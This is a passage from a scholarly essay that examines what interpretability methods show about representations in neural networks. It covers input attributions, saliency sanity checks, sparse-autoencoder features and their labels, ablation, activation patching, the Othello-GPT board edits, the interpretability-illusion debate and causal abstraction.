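A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or word, used too few examples, or used a linear probe on something the model encodes nonlinearly. The information may also be absent from the activations at the moment of the test. Chalmers distinguishes a currently active judgement from a standing belief, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network would keep standing beliefs in its weights, and a probe that reads activations could miss one unless the input activated it.

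## What input attributions and learned features show

A probe can test only for a property the researcher has already named. Two other families of methods don't require a name in advance, and both are called "feature attribution." In the older use, a feature is a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, and an attribution measures how much that part contributed to the output. In the newer use, a feature is a unit that a second network has learned to pick out of the activations, and the researcher reports which of these units were active on a given input.

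Input attributions and learned features support different claims, and Barez and colleagues survey them separately. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". An input attribution might show that "keys" contributed most to that choice, which relates a word to the output without describing any internal state. A list of active features might include one labelled "plural nouns". This describes an internal state but doesn't show whether that state affected the output.

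### Scoring the parts of an input

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a very small network to show what it can miss:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

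Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way. For part i of the input to a network F, the score is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so its average is 1/2:

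IG = (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1

This equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0). Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the function's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

A different baseline can give a different score. If we start from x = 1, the output never changes on the way to 2, and x gets a score of 0. The path from the baseline to the input can also change the scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows a straight line between these points and gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one everywhere on the line after the start. A method based on Shapley values gives each input half the credit, because it changes the inputs to their final values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues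 concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify five such choices and argue that researchers should report them, since the scores have a meaning only relative to those choices.

Once the researcher has fixed those choices, the scores can be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

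### Two networks with the same scores

Integrated gradients uses only the gradients of the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and think every attribution method should have it. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and the Shapley-based method SHAP also have it.

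For anyone who wants to know what a network represents, this property is a decisive limitation. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' own examples shows why. Take two networks, each with inputs x₁ and x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the outer brackets contain the same number, and when x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0, so the networks agree on every input. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks.

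Their internal states differ, however. One hidden unit in f equals x₁ whenever x₁ is positive, while the matching unit in g equals only the amount by which x₁ exceeds 1. If x₁ changes from 0.2 to 0.8, the unit in f changes too, but the unit in g stays at 0. A probe could tell these two values of x₁ apart from the hidden units of f but not from those of g. So even the information claim, the weakest of the four in "This layer represents grammatical number", can be true of one network and false of another with identical attributions.

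Similarly, two language models might compute the same function, one by working out the subject's number and the other by looking up sentences in an enormous table. The word "keys" would get the same score in both. That score would be good evidence that the choice of "are" depends on "keys", but no evidence that either model has a state for the plural.

Some methods respond to a network's internal arrangement. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT pass credit backwards from each layer to the one before, and they give f and g different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw, because training might produce either network by chance. Sensitivity to the internal arrangement doesn't help much with representation either, since the scores are still for x₁ and x₂ and don't show what a hidden unit represents. It is more promising to treat a layer's activation as the input to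 the later layers and score its parts. Those scores concern an internal state, but someone first has to decide what its parts are.

### Maps that survive a random network

Researchers usually display attributions for images as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. A simple edge detector can outline a bird in an image without using a trained network, so a saliency map that outlines the bird isn't enough to show why a network recognised it.

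In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

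Maps based on plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. For integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when the scores kept their signs. The outline of the bird was still visible after many layers had become random if the signs were ignored, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible in the map.

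Later work weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation also passed when the networks were trained on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise scores extremely well on the usual measure, because a noisy map never resembles the previous one.

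Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so it should stay dark on the map. When the researchers blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect better than plain gradients did.

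They do not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and for one whose weights are all random, the map is no evidence about what the trained network learned. But a map that changes may be faithful or noise, and we can't tell which from these tests.

### Scores that do not predict changes

People often treat an attribution score as a prediction about what would happen if the input were different. For example, researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guesses.

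The problem appears even with functions of a single input. In each row below, the function outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so by completeness the score must be 1.

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | none |
| x / 2 | 1 | output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | output falls |

The theorem generalises this to every attribution method that is complete and also linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Choose any score, and any way the output might respond to one input near its present value. Some network has both, because one can reshape the function far away, near the baseline, until the total comes out right. Now suppose that someone uses the score alone to answer a yes-or-no question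 about that response, such as whether raising the input would raise the output. Over all the networks that are possible, the chances of a correct answer that they can rely on satisfy:

P("yes" when the answer is yes) + P("no" when the answer is no) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of exactly 1. The theorem requires a class of networks that includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give correct answers.

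Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case result might never matter in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and similar methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the network many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real response.

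Two later papers examine correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, but it also shows that scoring whole groups of inputs can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated inputs matter equally, their ranking can flip about half the time from one equally good model to another. For example, both words in "these keys" mark the plural, so a ranking of the two may reveal little beyond which model a researcher happened to train.

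These theorems do not rule out using attributions to answer a precise question about behaviour. But even running the network 20,000 times would not distinguish f from g, because their outputs would match on every run.

### Learning a dictionary of features

Methods that look for learned features start from the activations. Examining each number in an activation separately often isn't enough, because many of these numbers respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

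*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. Suppose one feature pushes h up, the other pushes it down, and both are rare. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present. The error in this readout shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear readout always misses at least half of the variation in each feature.

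A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo superposition. It takes in an activation h and computes a strength a_i for each unit in a large set, nearly all of which should be zero on any one input. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up a direction d_i for each active unit:

a_i = ReLU(e_i · h + c_i)

ĥ = b + Σ a_i d_i

The weights e_i, the directions d_i and the constants b and c_i all come from training, which minimises the average of:

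‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty on active units, weighted by λ. The autoencoder learns without labels, finding whatever directions let it rebuild the activations from a few units at a time.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the original activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were in use.

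Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data was text only. Other features responded to flattery, secrecy and errors in computer code. Forcing a feature to a high value could change the model's output in a way that fitted the feature's label.

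They believe they missed most of the model's features, and they say they lack rigorous ways to test whether the features they did find capture its computations. Rebuilding activations from few units is only a proxy for what they want, and they have no ground truth to compare the result with. They also warn that a feature for lies or for dangerous AI does not show that the model lies or has malicious goals. The model might use the feature for dangerous AI, for instance, when explaining that it is harmless.

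### Where labels come from

The autoencoder produces numbered units, which then need labels. A researcher can label a unit by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. With millions of units, this job usually goes to another language model, which reads some of the passages and writes the label. A model then uses the label to predict how strongly the unit will fire on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

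For some features, Templeton and colleagues also asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a label matched about a thousand passages on which the feature fired, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did very well when it fired strongly, but at weaker strengths it also fired on other bridges and landmarks. A label based on the strongest examples can therefore fit those examples but leave out much of what the feature responds to. The researchers had no reliable way to measure, on a large scale, whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present.

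*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) shows how much a single label can leave out. Its method uses a language model to write five descriptions of each unit, one for each cluster of passages. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier study had marked as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, to personal experiences and to the words "a" and "an".

The same work scores each description by how well the unit's activity separates text written to fit the description from ordinary text. The score is an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The best of each neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. As a control, the researchers gave each neuron descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The best of five still scored 0.65, probably because five wrong descriptions have five chances to fit by luck, while the average of all five fell from 0.65 to 0.52. A score of 0.65 is thus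 almost worthless as a best-of-five score but fairly good as an average.

Even an excellent score, like a perfect probe score, shows at most that the unit is a receptor.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A high score might also be weak evidence about the network that produced the activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well for both.

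The result is not very surprising, because a random network still produces different activations for different words. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit that fires on "coffee", and the label "the word coffee" will predict that unit very well. The unit reflects the text, which the network has only scrambled. This fits Heap and colleagues' recommendation to use random networks as a routine control and to measure how abstract the features are.

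Another control leaves the model unchanged and restricts the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. This autoencoder scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests. So a good score doesn't guarantee that the model has learned anything, or that the autoencoder has found the directions that matter.

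These controls concern average scores, so they do not show that every feature of a trained model is an artefact. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the name of a function in a program if the function adds numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It fires even when the function only calls another function that does the adding. A scrambled copy of the words is unlikely to contain a unit like that. However, the evidence for this feature comes from tests designed for it, and most features have only an automatic label and a score.

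### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined such labels one at a time in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the labels. They reproduced the basic findings from Claude. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese.

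Other features did not match their labels. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", and seemed to respond to the letters "coff". One labelled as about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A feature labelled as concerning climate change was active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens.

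Ronge and colleagues also compared five features in layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee. For each label they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it best, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about cafés. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other four features did. Only two of the five features did so.

The study does not show how often labels fail, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples and studied a small model with far fewer units than Anthropic used. Some of the failures are easy to repair. The "coff" feature behaves quite consistently, so a better label would describe it well. It is harder to think of a label that suits the climate feature.

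We should therefore treat a label as a hypothesis about content, a view that Ronge and colleagues also find in work by Anthropic researchers. A researcher can test it by looking for inputs that separate it from rival hypotheses. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It also fired when a program divided by zero. They concluded that the feature responds to errors in code, and noted that other features probably cover other kinds of error.

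Testing of this kind can rule out some labels, but it can't always narrow them down to one. When the layer 29 feature fires on "coffin", it might be wrongly representing coffee or correctly representing the letters "coff". This is the disjunction problem again, and more examples of text will not solve it.

### Neurons or directions

Before asking what a state is about, a researcher has to decide what counts as one state, or vehicle. If the unit of analysis is a neuron, the vehicle is a single number in the network. If it is a direction, the vehicle is a weighted sum of many numbers. If it is a learned feature, the vehicle depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the network. For example, among three autoencoders trained on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

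The training objective can even favour a unit that the network does not use. Suppose a layer adds one direction of length 1 for plural nouns and another, at right angles to it, for animals. The activation for "dogs" is the sum of the two. An autoencoder with one unit for each direction incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. With a third unit that points halfway between them, it can rebuild the activation from that unit alone, at a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. If plural animals are common in the training text, the autoencoder can lower its loss by having a feature for them, and the label "plural animals" might score very well. But if the later layers use only the plural direction to choose the verb, the feature is the wrong vehicle for a claim about grammatical number.

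Neurons have an advantage over the features an autoencoder learns because they are working parts of the model. In a transformer's MLP layers, where researchers usually look for neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input and adds its own contribution to the residual stream. An autoencoder, like a probe, is something the researcher has added to the model.

Neurons have been criticised as hard to understand. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 neurons and 50 learned features, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Labels also predicted the activity of 100 randomly chosen features better than the activity of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so the features were not simply copies of individual neurons.

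Neurons could still be vehicles despite this comparison, because how mixed a neuron looks depends partly on how we count. A neuron that does one job when its value is positive and another when it is negative looks mixed only if we treat it as one unit instead of two. A neuron might also contribute one concept at a time but different concepts on different occasions, and a list of its strongest examples would include them all. Shi and colleagues add that mixed neurons don't prove superposition, because a network can store two features at right angles and still have every neuron respond to both, if neither feature lines up with a single neuron.

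A neuron might fire for plural nouns in some sentences and for quotation marks in others. We could call it one vehicle with an odd content, or say that two vehicles share the neuron and that other neurons indicate which is in use. The second description is better if later layers respond differently in the two cases, which a researcher can only find out by changing the neuron's value and observing the effects.

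## What interventions on activations show

A researcher can test whether a neuron or a direction affects a model's output by changing the activation partway through a run, running the later layers on the changed version, and comparing the output with the original. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength and reserve the upper grades for work that includes such an intervention. But a successful intervention often supports a weaker claim than the one people draw from it.

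### Four kinds of intervention

Suppose a model is given the text "The keys to the cabinet". Let m be the log-probability of "are" as the next word minus the log-probability of "is", so m is positive when the model gives the plural verb the higher probability.

Ablation removes part of an activation. A researcher may set a neuron to zero or to its average value, or delete one direction. If m then falls, the removed part was contributing to the plural verb.

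Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. A researcher can also patch a single direction v of length 1. If p_A and p_B are the positions of the two activations along v, patching from input A into input B gives:

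patched h_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Steering needs no second input. The researcher adds α times some direction to the activation and chooses α, so the change can be larger than any that ordinary text produces.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap as patching (some papers use the two terms interchangeably), but uses it to test a prediction. Researchers first write down a simple algorithm, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb". They swap the value of "the subject's number" between two sentences in the algorithm, swap the corresponding part of the activations in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same verb. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trying every pair of inputs is often impractical, so researchers use a random sample. They can also use gradient descent to search for the part of the activations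 that gives the best agreement, a method called distributed alignment search.

| Method | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|
| Ablation | average fall in m when part of h is missing |
| Activation patching | average change in m on input B when part of h comes from input A |
| Steering | average change in m when h becomes h + αv |
| Interchange intervention | share of input pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap |

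Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state their estimand, the quantity their method targets. Each quantity in the table depends on the prompts and on the particular change the researcher made. For example, setting a neuron to zero can have a different effect from setting it to its average.

### Control, reliance and uniqueness

People often conflate three claims when they interpret intervention results: that changing a state can alter the output, that the model normally relies on that state, and that no other state could serve in its place. A small hypothetical network can show how these claims differ. It has two units, each of which is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and its next layer produces a plural verb if either unit is 1.

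Suppose two units in a network are both 1 when the subject is plural and both 0 when it is singular, and the next layer produces a plural verb if either unit is 1. If we ablate one unit on a plural sentence by setting it to 0, the verb stays plural because the other unit is still 1. If we patch a 1 into the same unit on a singular sentence, the verb becomes plural. Each unit is therefore sufficient for a plural verb but not necessary. Now suppose the next layer requires both units to be 1. Ablating either one removes the plural verb, and patching a 1 into only one of them on a singular sentence does nothing, so each unit is necessary but not sufficient. Neither network keeps the subject's number in just one unit.

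We could also add a third unit that is 0 on every input the network receives but would produce a plural verb if we set it to 1. Steering this unit would always work, although the network never uses it.

Ablation can miss a state that the model uses if something else can do the same job. In large models, the substitute may be a backup component, which does little in normal runs and becomes active when a researcher ablates another component (McGrath and others, cited by Makelov and colleagues). Patching and steering can lead researchers to the opposite mistake of concluding that the model uses a state when it never does.

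Uniqueness is the hardest of the three to establish because it also requires testing the alternatives. When ablating a group of components changes a model's behaviour, Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence about the effect of that ablation, but "not yet a unique localisation". Most representation claims don't need uniqueness, since a model might represent the subject's number twice. A researcher needs it only to claim that a layer contains *the* representation of number.

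### Removing what a probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether BERT relies on the linguistic properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the activation directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's final, word-prediction step.

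Deleting directions harms a model's performance whether or not they are related to the property, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent, because in this experiment its input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
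|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In the clearest case, a probe identified phrase boundaries much better than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe identified a property and how much the property mattered for predicting words (rank correlation 0.085). They conclude that a high probe score does not imply that a later part of the network uses the information.

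The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. Six properties are too few to show that two quantities are unrelated, and the correlation does not account for the random control. Subtracting the harm done by random deletion gives a rank correlation of about 0.58 between probe accuracy and the remaining harm. This figure is just as unreliable, but it shows how much the correlation depends on the choice of baseline.

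The table also shows how much damage an ablation can do. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but random deletion alone lowered it by 82, so at most about five points of the fall are specific to grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues also checked for collateral damage by giving the deleted labels back to the model and retraining its final step. This restored accuracy to 92.7 per cent for fine parts of speech but only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the deletion of grammatical relations must have removed other things as well. Harding's account of use appeals to an idealised intervention that would change only the information in question, but real ablations can change much more.

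The null result in the first experiment shows only that BERT's final step did not rely on linearly decodable phrase boundaries to reproduce words it could see. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end. They also repeated the experiment with the target words hidden, as they are when BERT is trained. Accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Deleting the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9, and deleting the ends lowered it to 56.2, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5 and 57.3. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from its context.

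### Editing an Othello board

Ablation can show that a model's output depends on a state, but it doesn't test what the state stands for. To test that, it helps to replace one value of the state with another and predict exactly how the output should change. The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello.

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as F4, and had to predict legal next moves. Its input included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent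 of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any game that opened at C5, made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained nonlinear probes to read the board from the activations. At the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, against about 26 per cent for probes trained on an untrained network. *MetaOthello* (2026), a later study in which the same moves lead to different boards under different rules, describes a working definition in which a "world model" is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, the probe results would be enough to show that Othello-GPT has a world model, but they don't show that it uses the board to choose moves.

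To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activation step by step until the probe classified that square as holding a disc of the other colour. If it does, the model should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. After an edit to one layer, the next layer partly restored the original colour from information the edit hadn't changed, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end.

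They counted an error for each legal move the model left out and each illegal move it included. In 1,000 test positions, the edited model made 0.12 errors on average. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. In another 1,000 positions, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

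This is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because random damage would also change the predictions but would be very unlikely to turn them into the legal moves for one particular board. The results on impossible boards rule out the explanation that the edit merely made the model reproduce moves from some other game in its training data.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues described the state they had edited in terms of black and white discs. Their linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, so they concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler description. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").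 These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached about 75 per cent.

The two descriptions are easy to convert into each other if you know whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can do the conversion, which is why the earlier probes worked. The earlier edits could not settle which description is right, because changing a disc from white to black when black is about to move is the same change as turning it from "yours" into "mine". Both descriptions predict the same legal moves after the edit, so its success fits both.

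Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This gave 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 with no edit, so it worked as well as the more elaborate method. The result also supports the label "mine" over "black", because adding the same direction produces a disc of whichever colour is about to move, which a "black" direction should not do.

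Even this test cannot distinguish between some labels. By the rules of Othello, the discs that belong to the player about to move are exactly the discs that can close a trap on that move. No edit to the board could show whether the direction means "belongs to the player about to move" or "can close a trap", because both labels always apply to the same discs. The frog's "fly" and "small dark thing" raise the same difficulty, but a researcher can at least offer the frog a pellet, which is small and dark but not a fly.

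Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler ways to find the legal moves become available as the board fills up. Yet when they edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the model still followed the edited board, with 0.112 errors on average. So the edited state can control the output late in the game, but this doesn't show that the model ordinarily works out the complete board before choosing its moves at that stage.

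### Patching along an unused path

In a language model, researchers usually have no rulebook from which to predict the right answer for every edit. They often let an algorithm search for a direction that changes the output as desired when they patch it. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a search can find directions the model doesn't use, and they built a very small network to show how. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is:

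y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output therefore always equals the input. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although a nonzero value would change the output. The third unit passes the input through to the output.

Suppose we patch activations from input 5 into a run on input 1. If we patch the third unit, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. If we patch the first and second units together, the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. But if we patch only the direction halfway between the first and second units, the formula adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The second unit becomes active because the two inputs differ in the first. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch works through a path that is dormant in normal runs.

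Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and on average the model assigns the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other name. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on a signal about which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying this signal in one layer's MLP, a component that the earlier work had found to contribute little.

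Patching the direction found in the MLP activation removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. That would reduce odds of 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. But patching the entire MLP activation, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output reduced the effect to 13.5 per cent. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, so that the model now usually favoured the wrong name, and still removed 127.5 per cent after the same correction.

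Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that variation in a layer normally includes some directions that don't affect later steps, and they regard this as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations. They also apply the correction to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the signal. The patch then gives an output of 1.8 when it should give 5, so the genuine direction would fail the test too.

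The toy network is a poor place to try the test. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. If we instead rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both give 5. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden units can make the two directions swap roles. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components.

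A better objection to the GPT-2 experiment, from Wu and colleagues, is that the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They read this as a failure to find anything. A measure based on log-odds can show a large effect when behaviour doesn't change, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

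The two sides hardly disagree about what GPT-2 normally does. When Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves, they got 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Both sets of results support the claim that changing the MLP direction can shift the output, but not the claim that the model relies on that direction. Reporting which of these claims the patch was meant to test matters more than whether to call the gap an illusion.

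Wu and colleagues also found that the signal enters the residual stream mainly through one layer's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The two most important heads together reached less than 20 per cent, and recovering the full effect took nearly all of the layer's heads. A researcher who patched one head at a time would have found nothing, as with the invented network that needs both of its units.

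### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, lets a researcher convert an activation into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. If the map is a rotation, this amounts to swapping directions, but the map doesn't have to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if it can be any reversible function.

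They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, given four assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have an activation that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers.

Two invented algorithms for choosing verbs show how strange the result is. One has a variable for whether the subject is plural. The other has a variable that is 1 if the subject is plural or the sentence has an even number of words, but not both, and it corrects for the number of words before choosing the verb. Both algorithms always choose correctly. By the theorem, a researcher with an unrestricted map could find either variable in the same layer, with a perfect score.

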